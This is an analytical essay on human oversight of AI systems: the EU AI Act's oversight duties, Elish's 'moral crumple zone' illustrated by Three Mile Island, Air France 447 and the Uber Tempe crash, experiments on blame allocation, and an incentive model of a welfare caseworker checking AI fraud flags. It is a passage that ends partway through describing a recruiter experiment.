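# Overseer motivation, blame allocation and the moral crumple zone

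## What an overseer is asked to do

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system produces and can correct, override or stop it. Governments and companies use it as a safeguard where a wrong output can do serious harm, for instance in hiring, lending, medicine and welfare. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world by Green, one of the main critics of human oversight policies. Green found calls to limit decisions that machines make alone and an emphasis on human discretion. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

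An overseer is the person whose job is to monitor a system and to correct, override or stop it. One example is a caseworker in a municipal welfare office, where software compares benefit claims with tax, address and household records and flags some of them as probable fraud. She sees a score with each flag. If she confirms the flag, the office stops the payment and starts to reclaim money already paid. If she rejects it, the payment continues. Wrongly confirming a flag takes away a household's income, and wrongly rejecting one lets a fraud continue.

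Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as something an organisation sets up deliberately. It designates people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure, and they step in when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that their work lowers the probability and severity of harm. An overseer is a role rather than a particular person, so the caseworker who uses the software to decide claims can also oversee it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish checking single outputs in real time from slower work on the system as a whole, such as a developer's search for declining accuracy. The caseworker, who checks single outputs, may catch a flag that rests on an outdated address, but she is unlikely to notice that the software flags one nationality twice as often as another, because that pattern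 shows only across many claims.

### Provider, deployer and overseer

The AI Act divides most of the duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its authority in a professional activity. In the example, a software company is the provider and the welfare office is the deployer. The caseworker is neither, and the Act has no defined term for her. It refers only to the natural persons to whom the deployer assigns oversight.

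An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when an office commissions its own flagging software and runs it under its own name. Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an employer that builds an AI agent to sift CVs can take on a provider's duties in this way.

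Whether the welfare office's software is high-risk depends on Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Software whose flags lead the office to stop and reclaim payments appears to fit. The entry on public benefits has no exemption for detecting financial fraud, though the entry on credit scoring does. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. As ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* explains, this exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, and software that scores claimants on their personal records probably does that.

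The caseworker's presence does not change the classification. Popescu (2026), in *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook*, reads the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 to mean that a company cannot avoid the high-risk class just because a human formally remains in the process, and that how decisions are made in practice also counts. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) makes the same point about hiring, and in November 2026 still described the guidance as a draft.

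### What Articles 14 and 26(2) require

Article 14 concerns the system's design. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must be commensurate with those risks, with the system's autonomy and with the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be in a position to:

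- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too heavily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

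For the caseworker, this might mean a screen that shows which records triggered the flag, instructions that include the software's accuracy, and an effective way to reject the flag. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It requires no second reviewer for benefit decisions.

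Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the welfare office, competence would include knowledge of benefit law, and authority would mean that the caseworker can reject a flag and have the rejection stand. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

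Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) mentions the overseer's incentives. An office could meet the wording of both with a competent, well-trained caseworker who has full authority to reject a flag but whose targets and career prospects encourage her to confirm it. One could read "necessary support" to include a manageable caseload, although the Act does not define the phrase. The Act's fines could motivate the overseer, but they fall on organisations such as the provider and the deployer, so they affect her only through her employer's response.

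Neither article applies yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Under the Act, a system that conforms to these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but by October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared. The new dates do not depend on whether the other standards are ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

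The caseworker may have to wait longer still, because a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The office already has a weaker duty, which concerns AI literacy. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* reports that the Omnibus now requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, whereas they previously had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

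### The four conditions of effective oversight

Article 14 calls for effective oversight without defining "effective". Sterz and colleagues propose a definition. They take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. Options that exist only in appearance do not count, such as a stop button that does not work or a decision that nobody acts on. The caseworker has causal power if her rejection of a flag keeps the payment going.

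Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would lead to. The caseworker needs the file behind the score and some idea of when the software tends to err.

An overseer has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can take this ability away, and so can tedium. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander.

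To have fitting intentions, an overseer must want to mitigate risks while giving other relevant interests their due. She may fail to meet this condition because she is weakly motivated, has a conflicting interest or bears ill will. For example, a racist who oversees an admissions system may override it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

An overseer is effective, on this account, if and only if she meets all four conditions. Each is a matter of degree, and to call someone effective is to say that she is effective enough for the context. How much is enough Sterz and colleagues leave open. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, which gives them a short formula:

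Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions

The formula implies that an overseer without real power over the outcome cannot be effective, however hard she tries, and is not morally responsible for the failure. If people blame her anyway, she is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a human takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same arrangement, in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. Responsibility can also be shared. A welfare office with the power, knowledge and control to deal with a risk is responsible alongside its caseworker. Responsibility here is moral, and Sterz and colleagues caution against equating it with legal definitions, which differ between areas of law and legal systems.

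An overseer can also be fully responsible and still be ineffective. Suppose the caseworker can reject any flag, has time to read the file, and is rested and alert. The software has flagged a claim because a second adult is registered at the address, but the file shows that he moved out in the spring. She sees this but confirms the flag anyway, because rejecting it requires a written justification to her team leader, while confirming it takes one click and nobody asks about it. She had causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but lacked the intention to prevent the harm. Sterz and colleagues similarly note that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they can explain their decision well. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs.

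A more ordinary version of the case is harder to classify. The caseworker does not open the file, because the last hundred flags were sound and her targets count finished cases, so she does not know that this flag is wrong. If epistemic access means the knowledge she actually has, she fails that condition as well, and the formula excuses her from moral responsibility, which few people would accept. If it means the knowledge she could easily have obtained, only her intentions were at fault. The definition requires that the agent "has sufficient knowledge", which favours the first reading. An overseer who does not want to look will soon lack knowledge too, and Sterz and colleagues recognise that the conditions are linked in practice, since they list motivation as a support for epistemic access and self-control as well as for fitting intentions.

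The AI Act covers some of the conditions better than others. Sterz and colleagues match its provisions on overriding and stopping the system with causal power and self-control, and those on understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. Fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent" in the Act, which deals with people's actions rather than their motives. Its reference to automation bias comes closest to addressing the overseer's state of mind.

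### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. A caseworker shows this bias when she agrees with the software because it has already given an answer, but not when she reads the file and then agrees, even if she agrees almost every time.

The bias is especially likely when a system works well. Someone who has seen the software be right for months has a sensible reason to turn her attention elsewhere, and if nothing bad happens for some time, the result may be what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues allow that one could describe this as a loss of self-control or as intentions that no longer fit the job. The choice of description affects the remedy, because training and better screens may help a caseworker who tries to check and slips but will probably do less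 for one who has concluded that checking is not worth her while.

Article 14 requires only that the overseer can remain aware of automation bias. Sterz and colleagues find the provision oddly narrow because it leaves out other biases, as well as exhaustion and motivation. They also describe the research on human oversight as mixed. In some studies people missed faulty outputs, or overrode accurate ones because they trusted their own judgment too much, while in others they caught the machine's mistakes.

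### Two questions about the role

Articles 14 and 26(2) leave open whether the caseworker has reason to look closely at the flags, and whether she, the office or the software company is responsible when a wrong flag gets through. Anyone who sets up or has to judge her post therefore faces both questions.

How blame is assigned affects how carefully an overseer checks, because people look harder when looking changes what happens to them. If the office blames the caseworker for every wrong confirmation, even when the file contained nothing to find, reading carefully doesn't protect her. If nobody ever traces a wrong confirmation back to her, her only reason to read carefully is her conscience. If she gets into trouble only for overrides that turn out badly, her safest course is to confirm everything. The office decides how much time and authority she gets, and it has less reason to give her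 enough to prevent a failure when it can blame her for it.

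## How to tell whether a role will absorb blame for failures it cannot prevent

One way to predict where blame would fall is to look at how people assigned it after past accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) examines the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She focuses on how the public came to see these accidents rather than on new facts about their causes. Her term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody intends this.

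### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

At Three Mile Island, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The plant shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

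The operators did make a mistake, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that without human failures it would have been a minor incident. But the operators acted on wrong information, and Elish shows that many other people contributed to that. The designers built a control room that did not show the state of the plant. Managers knew about the clogged filters but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Newspapers reported "human error", by which they meant the operators' errors and not the designers'.

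On Flight 447, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so control passed to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the controls gave neither pilot any feedback about what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At the steepest angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

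French investigators named a combination of causes, including training and the feedback the system gave the crew. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

Three Mile Island supports Elish's argument better than Flight 447 does. The operators at Three Mile Island clearly lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. But Elish herself writes that the pilots of Flight 447 should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. They could have prevented their accident, while the plant operators perhaps could not. She adds that the aircraft's design and years of monitoring made the pilots' failure likely, and that the public account left this out.

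### Certification that covers only mechanical failure

Rules can settle who is at fault before any accident happens. A decades-old US aviation regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. The rule has not changed even though autopilots now do most of the flying.

Certification has a similar effect. According to Elish, the authorities certify an autopilot as software. It counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over when something goes wrong. Human factors research has found that people handle such sudden handovers badly because their attention drifts and their skills fade while the machine is in control. A crash caused by a bad handover is therefore a failure of the interaction between pilot and software, and no certificate covers that interaction. If the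 software met its specification, the pilot is the only remaining part that can have failed.

Elish takes the certification standard from US guidance for a class of smaller aircraft, so it illustrates the logic better than it documents how the Airbus on Flight 447 was approved. The logic also applies outside aviation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into industrial disasters to point out that accidents can happen even when every component follows its specification. The paper argues that AI developers overlook this when they test a model's accuracy or fairness and treat the result as evidence that the whole system is safe.

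In the welfare office from the previous section, the contract might specify that the software matches records correctly, that it has a stated error rate, and that a caseworker reviews every flag. A flag based on an outdated address would then be within specification, because the software matched the records it had and the agreed error rate allows for occasional wrong flags. Under the contract, only the caseworker's decision to confirm the flag could count as a mistake.

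### When a crumple zone forms

Elish gives the Therac-25 as an example of an automated system without a moral crumple zone. It was a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed a certain sequence of commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error message indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The press reported a computer malfunction, and patients and families sued the manufacturer.

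She draws several conditions from the comparison. A crumple zone is likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, when journalists need an explanation and investigators do not yet have one. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. A crumple zone is also more likely when the operators knew that something was wrong and appeared to be in a position to deal with it, as at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447. The Therac-25 technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, except that patients reported pain. The last condition is that the system largely performed as designed, which was true of the power plant and the aircraft but not of the Therac-25.

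A caseworker meets some of these conditions. A single flagged claim rarely makes the news, so a public scandal is less likely. But she has a screen, a file and a button for rejecting the flag, so she looks as if she could have prevented the mistake. The software may also have worked exactly as designed. If a newspaper later finds hundreds of wrongly stopped payments, all of Elish's conditions could be met.

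Her evidence concerns cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and she says she does not analyse legal liability, so a court might assign blame differently from the press. She still expects perceptions to influence formal decisions through media accounts and official accident reports, and she warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

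On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Elish discusses the crash, but she wrote before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had finished its work. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), allows a better test of her idea.

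The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened, and by then the situation was beyond what its braking could handle.

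The car had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber officials said the two systems were incompatible at the time, Streetsblog USA reported. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. The investigators found that the Arizona test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the operators in each car from two to one.

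Video from inside the car shows Uber's safety driver looking away from the road for an extended period, towards the bottom of the centre console, where, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, she had put her phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

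A county prosecutor's investigation cleared Uber of criminal charges over the crash (Awad and Levine, 2020), but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

She deserved some of this blame. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and Uber employed her to watch it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power, because she could have braked or steered at any moment, and she could easily have obtained whatever knowledge she lacked by looking up. A crumple zone in the pure sense, where the human could have done almost nothing, describes her case poorly.

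But Uber wrote the software that could lose track of a pedestrian, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and decided that one person per car was enough. Her inattention was also foreseeable, because watching a car drive itself is tedious and wears down self-control. A second operator or a system that monitored her gaze might have caught the lapse. An attentive driver could probably have prevented this crash, but only Uber could have removed the danger from every other trip its cars made. It was fair to blame her for not watching, but much less fair that she alone was convicted when so many of the failures were Uber's.

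Civil courts can divide fault more finely. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. In 2025 a jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. His distraction was at least as plain as that of the driver in Tempe, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. The verdict does not bind other courts, and he was a private motorist rather than an employee assigned to watch a system. Still, the case is evidence against assuming that the person closest to the controls must take all the blame.

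### Experiments on whom people blame

Newspaper stories and individual trials could give a distorted picture, so Awad and Levine ran experiments to test the pattern. Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers while a standby driver monitors and can intervene, and each can be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. For the machine, they rated either the car or the company that designed it.

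In some of the stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. The 786 participants in the first study rated the driver who made the mistake about 64 points higher on blame than the driver who made none. Whether the driver who made the mistake was human or machine made no reliable difference.

The results changed when both drivers were at fault because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in. Participants now rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine, and a second study with 382 participants found nearly the same gap. It arose because people judged the machine more leniently when a human was present:

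| What the machine did | Who shared control | Average rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards the pedestrian (first study) | Another machine | 68 |
| Steered towards the pedestrian (first study) | A human on standby | 57 |
| Drove the car alone (second study) | Nobody | 76 |
| Steered towards the pedestrian (second study) | A human on standby | 60 |
| Failed to intervene (second study) | A human main driver | 49 |

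The size of the effect is uncertain. In three further studies, one of them about cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the gap between human and machine ranged from roughly 3 to 11 points. Awad and Levine conclude that the public may react too weakly to faulty automation when a human shares control. They suggest that federal safety rules may work better than standards that emerge from jury decisions.

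These findings support a narrower claim than Elish's. In the stories that produced the gap, the human could have prevented the death. Where the human had done nothing wrong, participants blamed the machine. Adding an overseer seems to protect the machine and its maker from blame when the overseer has also made a mistake. This may be the most common situation for an employer, because an overseer who checks hundreds of outputs will sooner or later miss something she could have caught.

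*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which nobody can tell who made the mistake. In one experiment, 602 people read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had falsified customers' financial information or, in a milder version, given applications the wrong file numbers. Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a scale where 100 meant that all of it belonged to the employee. When the other team member was human, the employee received 51 points for the falsified information and 54 for the filing error. When it was an AI system, the employee received about 65 points in both versions, although nothing in the stories suggested that either team member was more at fault.

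Participants also saw the employee as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference. In another experiment, with 601 participants, the gap was 9 points among those who judged someone else. People who imagined themselves as the employee showed a similar shift, which is relevant to an overseer's own sense of responsibility.

The results come closer to a moral crumple zone, since participants blamed the human more without any evidence against her. But Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, which used short, imaginary scenarios and let participants divide responsibility only between the employee and the AI system. In a real bank, they could also have blamed the manager who designed the process or the company that sold the software, and it is unclear how much of the extra 9 to 14 points they would then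 still have assigned to the employee.

### Whether oversight requirements shift blame

Elish describes what happens after an accident, while Green, whose survey of policy documents the previous section mentioned, argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight can themselves shift blame. He cites evidence that people often cannot do what these policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. If so, requiring oversight gives little protection against a faulty algorithm but still makes it look safe enough to adopt. When harm follows, the vendor and the agency can blame the frontline employee who was supposed to catch the error.

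How far this holds depends partly on how bad overseers are, and the research on that is mixed. But overseers don't have to fail every time to absorb blame. A caseworker who catches half of the wrong flags does useful work, yet she can still be blamed for the other half, including those that no caseworker could have recognised as wrong from the file. The office may then feel less pressure to ask the software company for better data.

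One can reply to Green that someone has to answer for the decision, and a machine can't. Elish accepts that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that accountability makes people careful before they act. A scientist with access to an important computer system takes care because she knows that her actions can affect her future. An AI system that misuses the same access has no such stake, and all the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. If no human were answerable, nobody involved in the decision would have this reason to be careful.

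This shows that a person should answer, but not that it should be the person nearest to the output. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, discuss AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without asking for permission each time they act. They argue that whoever sets an agent's rules and limits must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions. Answering in this sense means owing an explanation to the people affected, which doesn't imply deserving punishment. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) makes a related argument for regulators. If rules treat an agent as something that decides, they assign accountability to a subject that doesn't exist, so responsibility should rest with the humans who configure the agent.

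Under both arguments, responsibility in the welfare office would fall on the manager who set the threshold for a flag and decided that a flag may stop a payment. The caseworker would still answer for whether she read the file.

### Employees named as owners of AI agents

Managers in 2026 are often told that every AI agent needs a named human owner. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us*, for instance, calls for an owner accountable for the agent's behavior as well as its benefits. The rule is meant to stop people from saying "the AI did it" and leaving the matter there.

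*The Moral Crumple Zone*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group consulted 29 experts in September 2026, and that 72% agreed governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The resulting article advises companies to name an accountable human for every decision and to govern the whole system, so that the developers and the company that deploys the agent share responsibility. The blog post applies Elish's concept to this advice. It objects that a company can name someone far more easily than it can set up a working arrangement for sharing responsibility, and that a court or a newspaper will look for the name first. A named owner who did not design the agent, cannot fully inspect it and has little power to stop it would then be a crumple zone.

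In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems at work. For each system they asked who had authority, meaning who issued the decision, and who was accountable, meaning who had to justify it or absorb its consequences. The clinicians had both, since an AI system might flag an anomaly on a scan but the radiologist made the final call. In the banks, automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans, and the staff had to explain the decisions to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for outcomes although authority has moved partly or fully to the AI system.

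Lee and colleagues chose a small sample to show contrasts, so we cannot infer from it how common the arrangement is. Having to explain a refusal to an unhappy customer is also milder than losing one's job over it. The distinction is still useful because people with the same job title and description may be in different positions. The caseworker is in the radiologist's position if she can reject a flag and the payment continues, but in the bank employee's position if the software stops the payment by itself and she only signs the letter.

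*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a written record of each important decision, started before anyone acts on it. The stated aim is to prevent committees from obscuring who made a decision, and explicitly not to make one person responsible for the failure of an entire institution. The record covers who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether the decision could still be stopped or undone, and what happened afterwards. It also names anyone who overrode a warning. An outside supervisor reads the whole record, but the names of those who objected are kept from the public so that junior staff can object without suffering for it.

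The proposal is untested, and a record protects an employee only if the people who assign blame read it. But such a record would improve on a bare list of owners, because it would show who bought the system, who set its limits and who ignored a complaint about it, as well as who approved the output.

### A checklist of control and blame

Whoever sets up an oversight role can look for a crumple zone before anything goes wrong. The method is to list the ways in which the system could fail and to ask, for each of them, who could have prevented it and who would be blamed. It helps to answer the two questions separately, since people tend to assume that whoever gets the blame must have been in control. For the welfare office, the result might look like this:

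| Failure | Who could have prevented it | Who would probably be blamed |
|---|---|---|
| The file shows that the flag is wrong, and the caseworker has time to read it | The caseworker | The caseworker |
| The file contains the same outdated address as the flag | The agency that keeps the address register; the office, by asking claimants before it stops payments | The caseworker who confirmed the flag |
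| The file shows that the flag is wrong, but her targets leave two minutes per claim | The managers who set the targets | The caseworker |
| The software flags one nationality twice as often as another | The provider and the office's managers, who can see figures for all claims | The office, if auditors discover the pattern; otherwise the caseworkers, one claim at a time |
| The caseworker rejects the flag, but the payment stops anyway | The provider and the office's technical staff | The caseworker whose name is on the letter |
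| Staff reported a recurring fault and nobody repaired it | The manager who received the report | The caseworker, unless the office kept the report |

An overseer belongs in the middle column only if she could have seen the problem in time and had a way to intervene. An office can check whether she could have seen it by taking a claim that it later found to be wrong and giving the file to an experienced colleague for the usual number of minutes, without revealing the outcome. If the colleague cannot find the mistake either, the overseer does not belong in that row. Several people can belong in the same row, as in Tempe, where the driver, the engineers and the managers could each have prevented the death.

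To fill in the last column, the office needs evidence about the organisation, such as whose name appears on its decisions, whom it disciplined after earlier mistakes and what its incident form records. If the form has a field for the caseworker's error but none for the software's, the files will mostly show caseworkers' errors. The contract with the provider matters too, especially if it describes human review as the safeguard against wrong outputs. When there is little evidence, Elish's conditions and the experiments can help the office decide whom to write down. People will tend to blame the overseer if the software worked as specified, if she appeared to be in control, or if she also made a mistake.

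In the first row the two columns match, so the office can reasonably hold the caseworker to account. Where her name appears only in the right column, the office has to either give her what she would need to prevent the failure, such as more time or access to the address register, or put in writing that someone else answers for it. A row with a manager's name only in the middle column deserves as much attention, because that manager can prevent the failure but has little to lose by letting it happen.

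## Working out whether an overseer has reason to check carefully

A caseworker may not read the file even when she has time to and it would show that a flag is wrong. Reading takes effort on every claim, while most flags are sound and few mistakes are traced back to her. A short calculation can compare the effort a careful check takes with what she gains from it.

### A model of the overseer's choice

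Suppose the caseworker can either glance at the score and confirm the flag, or open the file and read it. If she considers only her own interests, reading pays when:

AI error rate × added chance of catching an error × chance that the office traces a miss to her × her loss if it does > personal cost of the extra time

The following numbers are invented:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of flags that are wrong | 2% |
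| Chance of catching a wrong flag at a glance | 10% |
| Chance of catching it by reading the file | 80% |
| Chance that the office traces a miss to her | 5% |
| Her loss if it does | €2,000 |
| Extra time to read the file | 11 minutes |
| Personal cost of each extra minute | €0.50 |

Her salary covers the 11 minutes either way, so the personal cost stands for things like a missed target, a later finish or boredom.

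Out of 1,000 flags, 20 are wrong. She would catch 2 of them if she only glanced at the claims and 16 if she read them, so reading prevents 14 mistakes. The office would have traced 5% of those to her, and each would have cost her €2,000, so reading saves her €1,400 in total, or €1.40 per claim. Reading costs her €5.50 per claim, so she is €4.10 per claim better off if she doesn't read.

The people affected would want her to read. If each missed error does €10,000 of harm and reading prevents 14 of them per 1,000 claims, each check is worth €140 to them, about 25 times what it costs her. With the other numbers unchanged, she would break even if the office traced about 20% of misses, if her loss were about €7,900, or if reading took a little under three minutes.

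Even when the caseworker reads carefully, she misses 4 of the 20 wrong flags. Being blamed for those 4 gives her no reason to read carefully, because she would miss them either way. If all 20 were like this, she would gain nothing by reading carefully, however harsh the penalty. An office that uses its caseworkers as a moral crumple zone can therefore punish them severely and still get very little careful reading from them.

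Nobody does this sum for every claim, but the model only requires the caseworker to form a rough idea, over some months, of whether reading makes any difference to her. It also treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size, so someone who dreads a disciplinary hearing will check more than the model predicts.

### Why a better AI weakens the motive

If the provider improves the software until only 0.5% of flags are wrong, the caseworker's gain from checking a flag falls to €0.35. Her cost stays at €5.50, because a sound flag takes as long to check as a wrong one. The check is still worth €35 to the people affected, and on these numbers it would be worth more than €5.50 to them as long as more than about one flag in 1,270 was wrong.

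An improvement in the software can even increase the number of mistakes that reach claimants:

| Share of flags that are wrong | Her gain from reading | Does she read? | Wrong flags she confirms, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €7.00 | Yes | 20 |
| 5% | €3.50 | No | 45 |
| 2% | €1.40 | No | 18 |
| 0.5% | €0.35 | No | 4.5 |

When the software's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, she stops reading and the number of wrongly stopped payments more than doubles. At 2%, she still doesn't read, but claimants are slightly better off than they were at 10%. The danger is greatest when the software has become just good enough for people to stop checking. A weaker motive to check is therefore not by itself a reason to reject better software.

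Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* derives a similar result from a model of hiring. A recruiter sees an AI system's signal about a candidate and estimates the probability that the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1 to him. He can investigate at a cost C, which is less than one half, and then he always decides correctly. He therefore investigates only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, he investigates candidates whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise follows the AI.

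A more precise AI pushes more candidates outside that range. If the signal is worthless and the recruiter was unsure enough about the candidates to begin with, he investigates everyone and makes no mistakes. If the signal is perfect, he investigates nobody and again makes no mistakes. In between, he sometimes trusts a wrong signal, so his accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that effort always leads to the right answer. He expects that if people still made mistakes when they tried, accuracy would dip and then rise above its starting point.

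Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a model by the economists Athey, Bryan and Gans of whether a human or an AI should have the final say. In the model, having authority over a decision motivates people to gather information for it. An organisation may benefit from leaving a human in charge even when the AI would decide better, because the human then pays attention. If the AI is in charge and humans correct its errors, the arrangement works best when the AI is wrong often enough to keep them alert.

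Their model also includes what Athey calls antagonistic AI, which motivates people by producing results they dislike. Her example is a hiring manager who prefers applicants who look like him. If the company gives him an unbiased AI but leaves him the final decision, he may read every application closely in order to argue for his favourites. He would then be working hard toward the wrong aim, without what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. If the company lets the AI overrule him instead, he loses his reason to read the applications closely.

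### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua also tested his prediction in an experiment. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, at an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and had practice rounds with feedback. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications judged by each of the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

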